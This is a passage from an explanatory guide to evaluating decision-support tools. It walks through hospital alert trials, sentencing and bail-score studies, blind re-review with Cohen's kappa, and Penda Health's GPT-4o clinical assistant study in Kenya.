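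The solution is to estimate the effect separately for each length of exposure and then average the estimates. But effects can also change with the calendar date, for instance when a vendor updates its model at every site on the same day. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, found that a model built for one kind of change can give an estimate with the wrong sign when the other kind occurs. The organization should record the date of every update and decide before the trial which kind of change it expects.

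### SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In the SCREEN trial, published in *JAMA* in December 2024, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested an electronic sepsis alert. The tool used a simple rule to alert the nurse and the physician when a patient showed at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial is therefore evidence about alerts and the response to them, and provides little evidence about machine learning.

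The researchers randomized the order in which 45 wards in five hospitals switched on, five at a time, between October 2019 and July 2021. On the waiting wards, the software ran in shadow mode. Staff on wards with the alert had training and a set procedure to follow. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical trials, gives these results for 60,055 admissions:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
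|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Had COVID-19 on admission | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| Had a weakened immune system | 22.7% | 15.8% |

Patients with and without the alert died at almost the same rate, but after adjustment for period and ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Both results can be correct because the wards had the alert mostly in the later periods, when the pandemic had filled them with sicker patients. Similar death rates could therefore mean that the alert was helping.

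The whole benefit comes from the statistical model, though, which implies that about 150 more patients in the alert group would have died without the alert. No direct count can confirm this. A period effect removes only what the pandemic did to all wards equally, and the pandemic affected wards unevenly. Some became intensive care units, and the researchers had to drop them for those months. If staff tired of the alerts, a model that assumes a constant effect would also exaggerate the benefit.

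The other outcomes don't establish whether the alert saved lives. Staff responded to it, since patients who triggered an alert were about twice as likely to get intravenous fluids within 12 hours (14.4% against 6.8%). But with the alert, the odds of an emergency resuscitation call were 24% higher and the odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher. The extra treatment may have harmed some patients, or the model may not have adjusted enough for how sick the later patients were. In the second case, the model would also understate the reduction in deaths. SCREEN is moderate evidence that the alert saved lives, weaker than its p-value below 0.001 suggests.

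### Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert

Kaiser Permanente's *Advance Alert Monitor* uses a statistical model fitted to about 650,000 past hospitalizations. Every hour, it estimates the risk that a ward patient will need an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or die on the ward, within 12 hours. It sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) studied the system's introduction at 19 hospitals in Northern California between August 2016 and early 2019.

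The study compared 15,487 hospitalizations in which a patient reached the alert threshold at a hospital using the system with 28,462 in which a patient reached it at a hospital that didn't have the system yet. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. A regression with hospital effects and a smooth curve for calendar time, adjusted for age, diagnosis and severity of illness, gave a relative risk of death of 0.84 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Since about 8% of ward patients reach the threshold, that is roughly three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients.

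The method for identifying comparison patients was sound. The software had not been running in the hospitals still waiting for the rollout, so the researchers recomputed scores from stored records for all patients, including those who had triggered real alerts. Any flaw in the recomputed scores should therefore affect both groups similarly.

The order in which the hospitals started is a weaker point. The three with the most expected deaths and emergencies went first, in random order. Geography and the availability of installation teams determined when the other 16 followed. There is no sign that managers picked hospitals that were about to improve, but it can't be ruled out, and hospital effects would not correct for it. The comparison group also includes every eligible patient from the year before the first hospital started. If alerts were spread evenly over time, that year supplied about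 12,000 of the 28,462, so much of the study is a before-and-after comparison that relies on the calendar curve.

The raw death rate fell after the switch at all 19 hospitals, which is reassuring but would also happen if care was improving everywhere. Patients who never reached the threshold provide a better check. Their risk of death barely changed (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02), which counts against a general improvement in care, unless that improvement mainly helped the sickest patients.

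Two details of the analysis could also matter:

- *The regression assumes a constant effect.* Two-thirds of the alerted hospitalizations come from the first five hospitals, which had the system longest, so a growing or fading effect could distort the result in the ways described earlier. The paper's figures don't show which way, if either.
- *The analysis counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors.* The records seem to end with the study period, so some patients who triggered alerts in its last month may have died later without being counted. By then every hospital had the system, so all of these missing deaths would flatter it. Only about 6% of alerted hospitalizations fall in that month, however. Even if the study had missed all of their deaths, the death rate with the system would be only about one point too low, against a raw difference of 4.6 points.

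Taken together, these weaknesses make the size of the reduction uncertain more than its direction.

### What was the effect an effect of?

The 16% reduction at Kaiser Permanente reflects the combined effect of the score and the staff response built around it. Hospital staff never saw the alerts. Specially trained nurses working remotely reviewed the record of each patient who triggered one and called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. Hospitals with the system staffed that role around the clock with nurses who had no regular patients of their own. The rapid-response nurse assessed the patient and contacted the physician, who could start a rescue protocol or call in palliative care specialists.

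Escobar and colleagues found no consistent changes in tests or treatments that would explain the fall in deaths, and they couldn't rule out that it came from "broad institutional cultural change." This makes it harder to argue that the predictions saved lives by prompting earlier treatment.

Suppose 20% of high-risk patients die at hospitals with neither the model nor the nurses, 17% at hospitals with the nurses alone, and 16% at hospitals with both. Together, the model and nurses prevent 4 deaths per 100 patients, but adding the model to the nurses prevents only 1. A hospital that buys the software and hires nobody might gain even less, since no one would be free to answer the alerts. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef et al., 2014) tested something closer to the software alone by sending alerts to an existing rapid-response team. With the alerts,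 17.8% of patients were transferred to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without them. But the trial had only 571 patients, far too few to detect a one-sixth drop in deaths.

An organization that plans to adopt the same package doesn't need to separate the effects of its parts. One that needs to separate them can hire the response team at every site first, then switch on the tool site by site in random order. This measures the tool's effect where somebody is ready to respond. Alternatively, some sites can start with the team and others with the tool, until all have both. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) covers the analysis of such designs. They need care because a regression with two interventions can attribute part of one's effect to the other, as de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show.

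### CONCERN, which randomized hospital units

The CONCERN trial tested a tool without adding a response team. Its machine-learning model predicts deterioration from how nurses behave. If a nurse checks a patient's vital signs every two hours instead of the required six, the model treats the extra checks as a sign of worry. Nurses and physicians see a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports that 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States were randomized, 37 to the icon and 37 to usual care. The hospitals trained staff to use the icon but kept the same procedures for deteriorating patients in both groups.

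This was a parallel trial, with no staggered steps. Each health system ran it for a year, so its units with and without the icon went through the same months of the pandemic. The analysis therefore requires neither the parallel trends assumption nor a model of calendar time.

Of 33,024 hospital stays in the intervention group, 181 ended in a death that the trial counted, compared with 265 of 27,869 in the usual-care group. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with the tool (hazard ratio 0.644, confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025 with the same figure. This is a surprisingly large effect for a tool that displays a colored icon. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found at best small and inconsistent reductions in deaths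 from response systems built on warning scores.

The raw death rates of 0.95% with usual care and 0.55% with the tool probably exaggerate its benefit. By chance, the lottery put 12 intensive care units in the usual-care group and only 9 in the intervention group, and more patients die in intensive care. The widely quoted claim that the tool prevents one death for every 250 patients has the same problem. The hazard ratio is the better figure because it adjusts for time in intensive care.

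The way the trial counted deaths is a bigger concern. It counted a death only if the patient hadn't already had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care during that stay. Unplanned transfers were 25% more common with the tool, perhaps because it prompted staff to act sooner. That may well be good care, but it also means the trial didn't count any later deaths among those patients. The intervention group had about 60 more transfers than it would have had at the usual-care rate. If all of those patients had later died, their deaths would account for roughly half of the difference in deaths.

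The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any such event. If the icon led doctors to recognize dying patients earlier and discuss these orders with them, the exclusion would remove more deaths from the intervention group. A warning could plausibly have this effect, since Kaiser Permanente's response included palliative care by design.

The planned analysis would have included six months of pre-trial data, which could have shown whether death rates in the two groups of units already differed. The researchers dropped these data because patients moved between units so often, as they explain in the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025), the published version. Patients who moved could also spend time in both groups, which would tend to shrink the measured effect.

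CONCERN has the strongest design of the three hospital studies, and a result this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its estimate of the effect is less certain because the tool could influence which deaths the researchers counted. Counting every death in hospital and keeping each patient in the group of the first unit that admitted them would remove most of that doubt.

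## Score cut-offs and randomly assigned judges

The hospital studies were possible because managers or researchers controlled which units got the tool and when. Many organizations don't ask whether a tool helped until everyone has used it for years. Even then, routine administrative practices can make a fair comparison possible, because they treat similar cases differently for reasons that have little to do with the cases. Agencies often attach a recommendation to every case that scores on one side of a fixed cut-off, and courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty.

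### The jump at a cut-off

If a worksheet recommends release for scores below 35, a defendant who scores 34 gets the recommendation and one who scores 35 doesn't. The two are otherwise nearly alike, so if judges suddenly become harsher at 35, the recommendation is the likely reason. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design. The usual model is the one for an interrupted time series, with the score in place of the month:

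Yᵢ = β₀ + β₁Sᵢ + β₂Aᵢ + β₃SᵢAᵢ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is 1 if the judge jails defendant i and 0 otherwise, Sᵢ is the defendant's score minus the cut-off, and Aᵢ is 1 for scores at or above the cut-off and 0 below it. Judges tend to be harsher with riskier defendants whatever the worksheet recommends, and β₁ and β₃ account for that trend on each side of the cut-off. β₂, the jump at the cut-off, is the estimated effect of losing the recommendation.

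In a hypothetical court, judges jail 60% of defendants below the cut-off and 85% of those above it. The two groups' average scores are 20 points apart, and each point raises the chance of jail by 1 percentage point. The difference in scores therefore accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points between the groups, and the recommendation accounts for the other 5. This estimate depends on correctly measuring how the chance of jail rises with the score, which is easier close to the cut-off. But a narrow window around the cut-off contains fewer cases, so researchers choose its width to balance error in that measurement against error from having too few cases.

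The design fails if people can choose which side of the line a case lands on. A prosecutor who wants a defendant in jail might add a doubtful point to raise a score from 34 to 35. Researchers check for this by looking for a pile-up of scores just to one side of the line. They also look for jumps at the line in facts that the recommendation can't have changed, such as age or past convictions. If defendants just above the line have noticeably longer records than those just below it, someone may have been adjusting the scores.

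The cut-off can also be a date. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers) compares defendants booked just before and just after the adoption of a bail score. Release without financial conditions rose and pretrial detention fell, apparently mostly among poor defendants. Violent reoffending did not increase, but there was weak evidence of a small increase in other reoffending. This design is close to an interrupted time series and has the same weaknesses.

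### Virginia's sentencing score

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting a quarter of its nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission created a points-based score to select them. The score went into use statewide in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

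A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet after conviction. If the total is below the cut-off, they tick a box on the cover sheet labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment." The judge can find the exact score in the later pages, but the box stands out more. The box also saves the judge paperwork, because judges must justify departures from the guidelines in writing, and a sentence without jail counts as following them when the box is ticked. The jump at the cut-off therefore measures the effect of the box, including the paperwork it removes, rather than the effect of knowing the score.

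*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and had sentences about 23% shorter. The online appendix to the journal version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) estimates the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.3 months. Scoring just below the cut-off clearly affected sentencing, though the effect on sentence length could be small.

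Manipulation seems unlikely to explain the jump, because gender, race, age, past convictions, type of offense and the guidelines' recommended sentence don't jump at the cut-off. Looking for bunching there is not very informative, because the way the worksheet adds points makes scores pile up at multiples of three. However, staff completed the worksheet for only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible, and skipped it more often when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence. If prosecutors skipped it when they expected an inconvenient score, the scored defendants on the two sides of the cut-off could differ in ways that the records don't capture.

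The jump shows that judges responded to the box, but not whether they jailed fewer people because of it. The same 6-point gap would appear if the box cut incarceration by 6 points for those who got it, or if judges took a missing box as a warning and incarceration rose by 6 points for everyone else. Telling these apart requires a comparison with sentencing before the score existed.

Stevenson and Doleac made that comparison with difference-in-differences, using defendants who were never eligible for the score to estimate what would have changed anyway. These results come from the appendix, which covers 64,675 cases from two years before the change and two years after, with confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors:

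| Outcome for eligible defendants | Change relative to ineligible defendants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0 to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

The score was meant to reduce incarceration but did not. Judges instead shifted prison time from low-risk to high-risk defendants. In the working paper, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

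Moving prison time toward riskier people should reduce crime even if total prison time stays the same, but reconvictions didn't fall. This null result is much more informative than Dane County's because the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 0.3 percentage points, provided the two groups' trends were parallel. That is about 2–3% of the reconviction rate, since 12–16% of nonviolent offenders had a new felony conviction within three years. Some versions of the analysis show a statistically significant rise, such as 1.6 points when the three years start at release. But the estimated rise varies between 0.1 and 1.3 points depending on the comparison group, so the evidence against a worthwhile fall is stronger than the evidence for a rise.

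### Why reoffending did not fall

Judges followed the recommendation for diversion in only 44% of the cases where the box was ticked, and their departures varied with defendants' age, sex and race. Among defendants with the same score and guidelines sentence who appeared before the same judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, women about 12% shorter than men, and Black defendants about 13% longer than others.

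Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are less mature and so less to blame. The score counts youth against a defendant. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 points for having served five or more prison or jail terms as an adult. A judge who is lenient with a high-risk 20-year-old may have predicted the risk accurately. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier studies, which counted such decisions as prediction errors, may have exaggerated how much better than judges a score could do.

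The score also gave judges little information about who would be reconvicted. Given one person who was reconvicted and one who was not, it ranked the reconvicted person as riskier 58% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on many more variables, including race, and it reached only 59%. Prediction was difficult partly because the score covered only people with fairly similar offenses and records. For sentencing tools in general, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report figures from 57% to 75% in studies with more than 500 people.

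A third possible explanation is that prison made the riskier defendants more likely to reoffend, cancelling out the crimes it prevented. The cut-off can test this because it works like a small lottery for incarceration. The effect of incarceration is calculated in the same way as the effect of use, by dividing the jump in reoffending by the jump in incarceration. The working paper found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which counts against this explanation. But the jump in incarceration was only 6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.06 multiplies any error in the jump in reoffending by about 17. The result also applies only to defendants near the cut-off.

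### What strict adherence would have changed

The researchers then simulated the sentences judges would have given if they had always followed the box. The table shows two versions of this simulation from the appendix alongside what actually happened.

| Treatment of defendants with a ticked box | Change in incarceration, all eligible defendants (points) | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants (points) |
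|---|---|---|
| What judges really did | +1.0 | about +4 |
| No jail or prison for any of them | −19.3 | +12.1 |
| No jail if the guidelines recommended jail, 12 months of jail if they recommended prison | −7.3 | +7.6 |

The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), summarizes this as a trade-off between less incarceration and higher sentences for the young. In the table, the young are worse off only relative to older defendants. About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, so under the most lenient rule their incarceration rate would still have fallen by roughly 10 points, while that of older defendants would have fallen by more than 20. By overriding the score, judges kept young defendants from falling behind older ones, but also gave up most of the reduction in prison use that the state wanted.

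These totals depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. In another version, which also gives higher-risk defendants the average sentence for people like them, incarceration rises by 4.7 points. That rise is probably an artifact, because averaging prison terms with zeros always gives a positive sentence. The simulations also hold everyone's behavior constant, although prosecutors might have offered different plea deals if they knew that a ticked box guaranteed no jail. They can't show what would have happened to crime, because the people released in the simulations were actually in prison.

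### Strict judges, lenient judges and the people they detain

When a court assigns cases in rotation, each judge gets roughly the same mix of defendants. Judges differ in strictness, so lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained. Researchers can observe what happens after those releases, which gives them a way around selective labels.

Suppose Judge A releases 80% of defendants, and 12% of those released miss court or commit a crime. Judge B releases 90%, and 14% of those do. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, a judge who released all of 100 defendants would see 16 get into trouble. Judge A's 80 released defendants account for 9.6 of those, so the other 6.4 must be among the 20 whom Judge A detained. That means 32% of those 20 would have got into trouble if released, although nobody observed what any of them would have done.

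The calculation requires several things to be true:

- *Assignment has nothing to do with the case.* If one judge always works Saturday nights, the comparison must stay within similar shifts.
- *The line continues beyond the most lenient judge.* This is a mild assumption if some judges release 95% of defendants and a heroic one if none releases more than 60%.
- *Judges affect behavior only by releasing or detaining.* If lenient judges also arrange better supervision, the line mixes the two effects.

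Many studies of this kind also assume that a strict judge detains everyone a more lenient judge would detain. This assumption fails if some judges are better than others at recognizing risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a version of the method that doesn't need it.

### How many judges beat the score

One study covered 62 judges who handled 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw a report with scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The recommendation had some influence, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it changed from release to detention. But judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

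A judge may override a score because she predicts differently or simply because she is more lenient. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the score at the same release rate:

difference = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if she had released the same number of people in order of their scores

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, the second rate is the misconduct rate of the 85% with the lowest scores. She detained some of those people, so the researchers used the cases of judges who released nearly everyone with such scores to estimate how the detained people would have behaved. A positive difference means that the judge did worse than she would have by following the score.

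On average, misconduct was 2.4 points higher than it would have been under the score (standard error 0.5), an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the journal version. Without random assignment, best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants would leave the share of judges doing worse anywhere between 0% and 98%.

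The comparison holds up well. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The result was similar when they counted only arrests for new crimes or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. A machine-learning model would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points, raising the share of judges who did worse to 95%.

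Bail suits this method because the law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, the same calculation would count Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants as a lack of skill. Judges in the city may have pursued aims the law doesn't allow, but in every group of defendants the researchers checked, including groups by race, age and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the score.

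The paper's most striking claim, that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released people at random, is shakier. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be under half. The claim also depends on an estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the city had released everyone, below the 15.9% among those it did release. If both figures are right, the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%, making them safer than the people judges released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the detained group could have been just as risky as the released one. The paper points out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate, but it would also have raised the number of incidents from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

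It is also less certain than the headline suggests that some judges beat the score, because the 10% figure represents about six judges and its margin of error includes zero. Better evidence comes from splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse in the first half was on average 0.69 points worse in the second (standard error 0.27), so the differences between judges are at least partly skill. But with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too noisy to show reliably how good any particular judge was, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would struggle to identify them.

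### What the better judges seem to use

To study what distinguishes the better judges, the researchers divided the 62 judges into two groups. The more skilled group contains every judge with an estimated probability below 90% of doing worse than the score, so it probably includes some who do worse.

The more and less skilled judges used the score's inputs, such as age and criminal history, in nearly the same way, and they overrode the score about equally often. The researchers then modeled each group's habits by predicting judges' decisions from those inputs alone. If judges had stuck to these habits, the two groups would have done about equally well. The more skilled judges did better than that and the less skilled did worse, so the difference must come from how they used information not included in the score.

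The reports contained some of that information. Less skilled judges were harsher toward defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address, though these details did little to predict misconduct. They were more lenient than their colleagues when the report mentioned an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though such factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

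Less skilled judges also reacted more to unrelated bad news. After they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate in other cases fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The rate did not fall among more skilled judges, though the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group, but this was the only clear association among the eight characteristics tested, so it may be due to chance. Experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference.

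Part of the skilled judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 13 points more likely than the other judges to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions. As in Dane County, supervision may affect behavior apart from the release decision itself. A court that trained judges to read reports better, without also ordering more supervision, might therefore see less improvement than the study implies.

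Pressure to follow the score doesn't make up for a lack of skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing reelection were much more likely to accept a recommendation to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendant misconduct barely changed.

### Beyond the line and without the score

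A cut-off estimate can point in the opposite direction from a tool's overall effect, so extrapolating from it is risky. Virginia also had a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended sentence range. In the 2019 working paper, sentences just above its lowest cut-off were about 34% longer than those just below, so an evaluator who compared only these cases would conclude that the score had made sentencing harsher. But compared with the period before the score, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. The size of these drops is uncertain because sex offenders made up only 3% of cases. Judges seem to have treated a low score as permission to be lenient. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover, much as Albright argues for Kentucky's recommendations.

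Changing the cut-off also changes which people the estimate describes. Virginia first set its cut-off for nonviolent offenders to identify the lowest-risk quarter, then raised it in 2004 and revised the score in 2013. According to *Judging Risk*, a study of how the state's judges used the score, 46% of the offenders the score covered in 2016 counted as low-risk. By then, the people at the cut-off differed from those in the 2003 and 2004 cases behind the original estimate.

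Neither design can detect a change in how judges handle all their cases. If judges learn to think harder about risk by working with a score, they will do so in cases on both sides of the cut-off. This can also change their decisions about the ineligible defendants in Virginia's comparison group.

The bail study has the same gap, because every judge in it had the score in every case. It compares judges who have the score with the score alone, so it is good evidence that most overrides were worse decisions than following the score would have been. It doesn't show whether those judges decided better with the score than they would have without it. The city had been giving its judges scores since the mid-2000s, and by 2016 it had no judges without scores to compare them with.

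## Blind re-review of decisions

The designs so far all compare recorded outcomes, such as arrests, deaths or hospital visits, but many consequential decisions leave no such record. If a clinic prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, the patient recovers anyway, and the recorded outcome doesn't show the mistake. In a *blind re-review*, experts judge past decisions without knowing whether the decision-maker had the tool. This also avoids the selective labels problem, because an expert can judge a refusal as easily as an approval.

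Re-review supplies an outcome measure, but the organization still needs a lottery, a staggered rollout or a baseline to ensure that the decisions made with and without the tool concerned similar cases. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, call retrospective record review the gold standard in research on medical error. But a reviewer's verdict is still an opinion, so an evaluator has to measure how reliable it is.

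### The procedure

1. *Draw the sample at random from all the decisions in each group.* Complaints and bad outcomes alone would not be a fair sample.
2. *Remove every trace of the tool, and of how the case ended.* Obvious traces are the tool's output and any mention of it, but a date can also give the group away if the tool arrived on a known day. In the protocol for a trial in emergency departments, *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors*, the researchers planned to hide the date, period and group on every chart. The ending has to go because people who know it judge the decision by it.
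3. *Shuffle the records and give each reviewer some from both groups.* Reviewers differ in strictness, and their standards can drift as they work through a pile. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for reviewing 4,000 hospital records from two periods, gives each of 80 reviewers records from both periods at every one of 20 hospital organizations.
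4. *Fix the error scale before anyone reads a record.* Each point on the scale needs an example, so that "serious" means the same thing to every reviewer.
5. *Have at least two reviewers judge independently.* If that costs too much for every record, a random share is enough to measure agreement. The hospital plan has 800 of its 4,000 records reviewed twice.
6. *Settle disagreements by a fixed rule.* In the trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, describe, two physicians judged each case separately and discussed any disagreement, and a third decided if they still disagreed. The evaluator should calculate agreement from the ratings made before the discussion.

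A good error scale also measures how serious each error is. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025), the plan for a study in Nigeria, bases its scale on published estimates of healthy time lost. An adult loses an estimated 20 minutes when given a malaria drug for a cold, nine weeks when uncomplicated malaria goes untreated, and 23 years when given the wrong antibiotics for septic shock. Reviewers choose the two benchmarks that an error falls between and place it on a slider. This puts false positives and false negatives on one scale, so reviewers don't need a separate ratio to weigh them against each other.

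### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 decisions, each flags 20 as wrong, and they agree on 84:

| | Second reviewer flags it | Second reviewer does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First reviewer does not | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An agreement rate of 84% sounds high, but two people flagging 20 decisions each at random would agree on 68 on average. They would both flag 4 (20% of 20) and both pass 64 (80% of 80). *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers achieved:

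κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It depends on how common the flagged verdict is, which makes values hard to compare between studies. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the example of two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the verdicts were "yes". With the same number of agreements split evenly between "yes" and "no", it would have been 0.77. Researchers often describe kappa values with labels such as "moderate" or "substantial", but *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* notes that the people who proposed those labels called them arbitrary.

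Careful reviewers can still disagree often. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a study of harm from medicines, one team of experts reread the same records a year later and agreed well with its earlier verdicts (kappa 0.74), but agreement between different reviewers was only 0.24. The sample was small, but this suggests that reviewers have stable but different standards. If one group's records mostly went to the strict reviewers, the tool would appear to change the error rate when it had not.

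### Reviewer error shrinks a real difference

Kappa measures whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Two quantities describe their accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound decisions that a reviewer passes. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.9, and a tool cuts the true error rate from 20% to 15%:

| | True error rate | Wrong decisions flagged | Sound decisions flagged | Error rate the reviewers report |
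|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20% | 14% | 8% | 22% |
| With the tool | 15% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 19% |

The reviewers report a fall of 3 points when the true fall was 5. In general:

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Here the multiplier is 0.6. The relative reduction shrinks even more, from 25% to 14%, because sound decisions flagged by mistake raise both rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the study would need about 2,800 decisions in each group, compared with about 900 if the reviewers were perfect.

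The multiplier also depends on how an organization combines several reviewers' verdicts. If reviewers make mistakes independently, taking the majority verdict of three raises the multiplier to 0.76, so the 5-point fall would show up as 3.8 points. Counting an error only when two reviewers both flag it lowers the multiplier to 0.48, because they often miss different errors.

This arithmetic is reassuring for an evaluator who finds a benefit, because random reviewer error can only have made the benefit look smaller. But this holds only if reviewers are equally accurate for both groups of records, which may not be the case if the tool changes how people write up their decisions.

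### Penda Health's study in Kenya

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

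Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the introduction of an AI decision-support tool at 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the officers in each clinic to get the tool, and 57 officers with it and 49 without it took part. The researchers then drew a random sample of 5,666 visits, removed the patients' identities, and had 108 physicians rate the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment on five-point scales with worked examples. The two lowest scores counted as errors. The physicians knew the visits came from Kenyan clinics but knew nothing about the tool or the study.

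The abstract reports 39,849 visits, which is probably an error. The paper gives 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, a total of 39,579. OpenAI's page about the study gives 20,859 visits with the tool, apparently with two digits swapped. The error doesn't affect the ratings, which come only from the smaller sample.

| Type of error | Reduction, main period (from March 1) | 95% confidence interval | Reduction, first month |
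|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22–41% | 17% |
| Tests | 10% | 1–19% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 6% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 4% |

In the main period, this amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The intervals treat visits as independent, although each officer handled hundreds. When the researchers accounted for this and for differences between clinics, the estimates for diagnosis and treatment barely changed, and the estimate for history fell to 25%.

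The first month's reductions for diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. Officers with the tool were leaving red alerts unresolved about as often as their colleagues, for whom the tool ran in shadow mode without showing its alerts. In March, Penda began coaching the officers who had the tool, telling each how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers and praising those who responded well. Their rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The 13% and 16% figures therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, just as Kaiser Permanente's results reflected both an alert and a nursing team.

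Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits and often disagreed, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29, and nobody resolved the differences. If the physicians' mistakes were independent and equally common in both groups, the true fall in diagnostic errors could have been up to about twice as large as reported, by the arithmetic above.

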